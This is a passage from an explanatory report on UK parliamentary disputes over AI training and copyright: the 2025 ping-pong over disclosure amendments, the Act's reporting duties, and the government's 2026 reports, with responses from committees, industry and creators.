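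Most Labour peers stayed loyal to the government. Four voted against it in January and seven on 12 May. The number rose to 18 on 19 May, the most in any of the five votes. The 18 included the fertility scientist Lord Winston and the former deputy party leader Lord Watson. The number fell to seven on 2 June and five on 4 June, when the whole bill seemed to be at risk. Knight was one of the 18, but he voted with the government on 4 June.

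### How financial privilege defeated 49B and 49D

When the two Houses disagree on a bill, it passes between them until they agree on the same text, a stage known as ping-pong. The Commons has an advantage at this stage because it claims the final say on measures that involve public money, a right called financial privilege. According to Parallel Parliament, the deputy speaker, Nusrat Ghani, told MPs on 14 May that amendment 49B engaged this privilege. Jones later indicated that the difficulty was the cost of enforcement.

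MPs could still have accepted 49B, and Ghani would then have recorded that the Commons had waived its privilege. But the government had a majority, and Bryant said a waiver would not be appropriate. The Commons then told the Lords in one sentence that the amendment "would involve charges on public funds" and that MPs would offer no further reason. By convention, the Lords do not insist on an amendment that the Commons has rejected on these grounds, so Kidron had to propose a different one.

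She complained the next day that the government had used "procedure rather than policy", just after a minister told peers that the country had fought a civil war over taxes and the primacy of the Commons, and that it was not for the Lords to criticise. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* records the exchange.

Kidron made enforcement optional in amendment 49D, but the Chair ruled on 22 May that it also engaged financial privilege. Two MPs objected that the amendment said only that ministers "may" provide for enforcement, so it did not oblige them to spend anything. The deputy speaker answered, correctly, that this was a matter for the Chair and not for the government, but the government's majority decided whether to waive the privilege. Ministers would probably have won both votes anyway. Financial privilege mattered because it spared the Commons from giving a policy reason and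 prevented the Lords from sending back the same text.

Financial privilege did not apply to amendment 49F, which would have required ministers only to make a statement and publish a draft bill, so the Commons had to explain why it rejected the amendment. It said that the statement was unnecessary, because the government already had to publish a report and an economic assessment, and that three months was too soon for draft legislation. The Lords were free to disagree, and on 4 June they insisted on 49F.

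### The risk of losing the bill

The vote of 4 June brought the Houses close to double insistence, in which both insist on their positions without offering an alternative and the bill falls. MPs could accept 49F, offer something else, or insist on rejecting it and lose the whole bill. Jones had warned peers, in a speech reproduced by Westminster Brief, that it would be "unprecedented" to collapse a bill that did nothing to weaken copyright. The bill's other measures included new offences covering sexually explicit deepfakes. Parallel Parliament records Berkeley's reply that this was Kidron's last stand and that nobody was trying to defeat the bill. The reply was reassuring, but ministers could also infer from it that the threat was limited.

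On 10 June the Commons insisted on rejecting 49F but offered wider reporting duties in its place, which avoided the deadlock. The Lords gained almost nothing new by insisting, because Jones had already promised these duties on 2 June and the government had offered amendments in place of 49F on 4 June, before peers voted.

Berkeley made a last attempt with 49U on 11 June. It was an amendment in lieu, a new text replacing the one the Commons had rejected, so peers could have voted for it without insisting on 49F again. According to Westminster Brief, he said he did not want a vote but would have "no choice" if the government gave no meaningful response. He repeated that neither he nor Kidron wanted to collapse the bill, and said they wanted a better relationship with ministers. Five days earlier, Kyle had announced a cross-party working group of parliamentarians, which offered a starting point.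 Another government defeat would have sent the bill back to a Commons that had rejected every earlier version, and put the promised reports in doubt. Berkeley withdrew 49U, the Lords accepted the government's offer, and the bill received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025.

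## The promised reports and what the government has done since

The offer that peers accepted on 11 June 2025 became sections 135 to 137 of the Act. Section 135 required the science secretary to publish an assessment of the economic impact of each of the consultation's four options on copyright owners and on people who develop or use AI, including individuals and small firms. Section 136 required a report on the use of copyright works in AI development, and section 137 required a statement to Parliament on progress on both documents.

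The Lords' resistance had improved these duties. In May 2025 ministers offered an impact assessment and a report on transparency, technical solutions, access to data and licensing within 12 months. Hansard records that Bryant presented the final offer to MPs on 10 June. By then, ministers had cut the deadline to nine months, added the progress statement and extended the report to cover enforcement and models trained overseas.

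The final wording of section 136, in Part 7 of the Act, required the science secretary to "consider, and make proposals" on each of five topics, and the proposals had to cover AI systems developed outside the UK too. But a minister who proposes to wait and see appears to meet this requirement. The three sections do not oblige the government to change the law, and when an MP asked Bryant to promise a timetable and a bill, he refused.

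On 11 June Lord Forsyth asked why ministers would not at least take a power they could choose to use later. Jones told the House of Lords that "the powers we already have are sufficient" to make regulations once the work was finished. She did not name those powers, and her answer is hard to reconcile with Kyle's view, three weeks earlier, that Parliament should settle the matter in a full bill. She also assured peers that the report would propose ways to give copyright holders "as much protection as possible" through transparency, enforcement and remuneration.

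### The progress statement and the Lords committee

The science department (DSIT) published its progress statement, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 15 December 2025, three days before the deadline. Most of it describes process. The government had promised that people, not software, would read every consultation response, so the Intellectual Property Office had assigned about 80 officials to the task. Ministers had held round tables in July and September. Four expert groups, on technical standards, transparency, licensing and wider support for creators, had each met once, all between 24 November and 4 December. The cross-party group of parliamentarians had met twice, once with MPs and once with peers. Work on the impact assessment had begun.

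That is a slow start with only three of the nine months left, even allowing for 11,500 responses read by hand. The transparency group was exploring what legal duties of disclosure could include, such as summaries of training data or information about crawlers, and how the duties could vary between kinds of company. So a statutory duty was still under discussion in December.

On 6 March 2026, twelve days before the government's own deadline, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *AI, copyright and the creative industries*. Baroness Keeley, a Labour peer, chaired the cross-party committee. Its members included Lord Knight, who had rebelled over the disclosure duty in 2025, and Lord Tarassenko, who had voted against most versions of it. The committee argued that UK copyright law was not outdated. It blamed widespread unlicensed copying and developers' secrecy about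 it, which left right holders unable to enforce the law.

The committee wanted ministers to rule out an exception with an opt-out at once, and to publish a final decision on AI and copyright within a year. It also recommended a statutory duty of disclosure, detailed enough to be useful to right holders without overburdening small British AI firms. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that the scheme would include confidential disclosures to a regulator. These would keep sensitive details from developers' competitors, but also from the photographer in Leeds. The committee also called for protection against harmful outputs "in the style of" a particular creator, which would be a big step because copyright has never covered style.

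Right holders were pleased with the recommendations. In *BCC welcomes recommendations of Lords Digital and Communications Committee report*, a director of the British Copyright Council agreed that ministers "must decisively rule out any copyright exception". The trade body techUK (2026) disagreed with them and asked for more clarity about how to encourage text and data mining, which it said would attract investment in developing, deploying and fine-tuning AI.

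### What the government decided in March 2026

The government published its report on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed, and wrote in it that a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". The culture secretary had told MPs much the same in September 2025. Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as science secretary, went slightly further in a written statement, UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), and said that the government had no preferred option. But ministers did not rule out option 3 or adopt another option.

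The government gave several reasons for waiting. The two sides did not agree, the evidence was thin, and US litigation over fair use was still under way. The EU was reviewing its transparency rules, and the licensing market was still growing. There is a reasonable case for waiting, because a British exception designed to compete with American law could look pointless if the American courts turned against developers. UK law also already forbids most unlicensed commercial training in the UK, so delay harms right holders less than it would under a permissive law, though it leaves them without the information they need to enforce their rights.

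Ministers agreed that greater transparency helps right holders assert their rights, but proposed only to develop best practice with industry and experts, which would "inform any future potential legislation". Technology companies had asked for high-level, industry-led commitments of this kind. But developers can ignore best practice, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to do so. The proposal is thin compared with what Jones had told peers the previous June. Ministers also planned to watch how disclosure rules work in the EU and parts of the United States. Those rules may help British right holders a little, because anyone can read a public summary of training data, but a summary is unlikely to mention an individual work such as the harbour picture.

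The decision not to intervene in licensing "at this stage" was less contentious. Many right holders did not want licensing legislation either, because they expected a market to grow by itself once developers had to disclose what they used. The government did continue with its Creative Content Exchange, a planned marketplace for digitised cultural material that it was piloting with public institutions.

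Parliament had specifically asked for proposals about models trained abroad. Ministers proposed only to "continue monitoring global developments and judicial outcomes", which barely counts as a proposal. The law therefore stays as the High Court interpreted it in the Getty case, subject to the appeal.

The clearest change to copyright law that ministers proposed was to remove protection for computer-generated works with no human author, a subject the Act had not required them to address. UK law has protected these works since 1988, but the government found no evidence that this protection was still valuable. Works that people make with AI's help would keep their copyright. A company that had a machine produce a picture without any human creativity could no longer use this protection to stop others copying it. The change would not affect AI training, and Parliament would have to amend the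 1988 Act first.

Ministers were more tentative about digital replicas, which are AI copies of a person's voice or face. A singer may have rights in a recording, but copyright does not cover the voice itself. The government agreed that existing law leaves gaps and said it would explore remedies, possibly including a new personality right.

Kendall's statement set out a work programme based on these positions. She promised a consultation on digital replicas in the summer, and a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content that would publish an interim report in the autumn. She also promised, without giving dates, a review of how creators can control their work online, including best practice on input transparency, and a working group on independent and smaller creative organisations.

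### An impact assessment without money values

The UK Government published its economic assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on the same day. It does not put a monetary value on any of the options or rank them. Officials explained that the evidence and the international situation were changing too quickly, and that a full assessment would accompany any future legislation. This probably satisfies section 135, which requires an assessment but does not mention figures. But MPs and peers had wanted the document to help them choose between the options, and it is of limited use for that. Officials did describe who they expected to gain and lose.

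| Option | Right holders | AI developers and users |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no change | The licensing market probably grows, depending partly on the law in other countries. | Copyright remains a significant constraint on training general-purpose models in the UK, and may slow the wider development and use of AI. |
| 1: licensing in all cases | Licensing and payment may increase. | If licences cost too much, some foreign developers may delay their best models in the UK or leave, which would hurt all sectors, including the creative industries. |
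| 2: broad exception | There is less incentive to invest in new work. | This is the best option for the growth of the AI sector, though other barriers could limit the benefit. |
| 3: exception with opt-out | The effect is uncertain and depends on how many people opt out and whether the opt-out works. | The UK becomes more attractive than it is today, but less so than under option 2. |

Officials wrote in the assessment that they were not aware of any frontier foundation models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, being trained in UK data centres. This is consistent with what the large AI companies had told the government, though it does not prove that no such training takes place. British staff help to develop these models, and their work contributed about £2 billion to the economy in 2024, but designing a model involves far less copying than training it.

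So the UK has little or no frontier training to lose by keeping its rules. For the same reason, the opt-out would have given right holders little control over the largest models. Officials acknowledged that reserving their rights was unlikely to have much legal effect on training in other countries.

The economic totals for the creative industries and AI overlap, though both sides have been tempted to argue from the size of their industries. The Lords committee compared £124 billion for the creative industries in 2023 with £11.8 billion for AI in 2024. On the government's newer figures, the creative industries contributed £146 billion in 2024 and AI about £12 billion, a ratio of about twelve to one. But £62 billion of the creative total comes from IT, software and computer services, a category that includes a significant part of the AI sector. Without that category, the creative industries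 contributed £84 billion.

Even corrected totals would not settle the question, because they measure an industry's size, not how much a change in copyright would affect it. Suppose an exception cost the creative industries outside software 1% of their output, or £840 million. The AI sector would have to grow by an extra 7% to make up for it. But AI also benefits the firms that use it. The government cites an OECD estimate implying that adopting AI across the economy could add £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030. If the exception raised that gain by 1%, it would add between £550 million and £1.4 billion, which might or might not cover the loss. The answer depends on these percentages, which nobody has estimated. The OECD figure also covers all AI adoption, much of which would presumably happen whatever Parliament did about copyright.

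The assessment is more useful on disclosure. Officials counted it as a market failure that right holders do not know what developers have used. This hinders enforcement, as Kidron had argued, and makes it hard for right holders to judge what a licence is worth. Officials cited one survey of musicians in which 99% said that developers had scraped their work without consent, and another of visual artists in which only 22% had identified such use and 63% were unsure. The first figure probably reflects what musicians believe more than what they can show. The second survey is better evidence for a duty to disclose, since it suggests that most of the artists could not tell whether their work had been used. It is a little odd that the government published this analysis on the same day that it settled for best practice.

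### From the spring to December 2026

Some right holders were content with the government's caution. *In response to the UK Government DSIT DCMS IPO report on copyright* (2026), from the Association of Learned and Professional Society Publishers, "fully" supported the government's commitment to evidence-based reform. That makes sense for publishers who already license their material and mainly feared a new exception.

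On 15 May the government replied to the Lords committee, mostly repeating what it had said in March. It stated more firmly than the consultation paper had that AI developers must get permission and licences for copyright works unless they can show that an existing exception applies. But it gave no date for a final decision. Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI* notes that the government still did not explicitly rule out a broader TDM exception.

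Ministers also told the committee that disclosure rules could be costly for smaller companies or push AI training overseas, according to SCL's summary for technology lawyers, *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). The concern about cost is reasonable, although the committee had recommended the rules for large developers in particular. The concern about training moving overseas is weaker, because companies would have no reason to move if the rules applied to everyone serving British users.

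Keeley welcomed the government's retreat from option 3 but said that "best practice alone" would not promote licensing or make developers comply. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), she also suggested a step that would not need a new law. The government had just launched a fund to invest in British AI companies, and she thought it could require the companies it supported to be more open about their data and to respect copyright. This would not affect the large American developers, but it would show whether detailed disclosure is feasible.

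Phelan's parliamentary petition, *Protect creators' rights*, opened on 29 April and asked for a law requiring developers to disclose the works they train on in enough detail for creators to identify their own. It passed 10,000 signatures in August, which obliged the government to respond. The government replied on 27 August that it was still considering what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide, much the same questions its transparency group had discussed the previous December. It said that a statutory duty was among the proposals under consideration, and that the review announced in March would inform whether there was "an appropriate role for government".

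By then Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. In August, *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (Keeley, 2026) put that case to him. The government had also reorganised its departments. A new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade replied to the petition, and the culture department had added "Digital" to its name.

The reorganisation left it unclear who was in charge of AI and copyright. On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative MP who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries. The letter, the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *AI and copyright* (2026), first asked which minister was now responsible. The petition reply suggests that the business department was handling at least some of the work, but Dinenage evidently did not think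 this settled the question.

Dinenage also asked about the March promises, including when the consultation on digital replicas, due in the summer, would begin and when the government would publish its review of creators' control over their work. She asked what progress it had made in setting up the labelling taskforce, and whether the interim report would still appear in the autumn. SCL had reported in May that the taskforce already existed, so either that report was premature or the government had not told the committee much about it. Dinenage asked for a reply by 30 October. By early December, there were no reports that the government had replied, started the consultation or published the review.

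On 30 November the performers' union Equity released an open letter asking the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, for personality rights that would let people object to unauthorised AI replicas of themselves. Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Judi Dench were among the signatories, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), and Equity said that more than 5,000 of its members had signed. The signatories wanted the rights to cover appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement, and to protect politicians and the public as well as performers. Their claim that there are "no protections in place" is too strong, since the government had found in March that existing law covers some, but not all, replicas made without consent.
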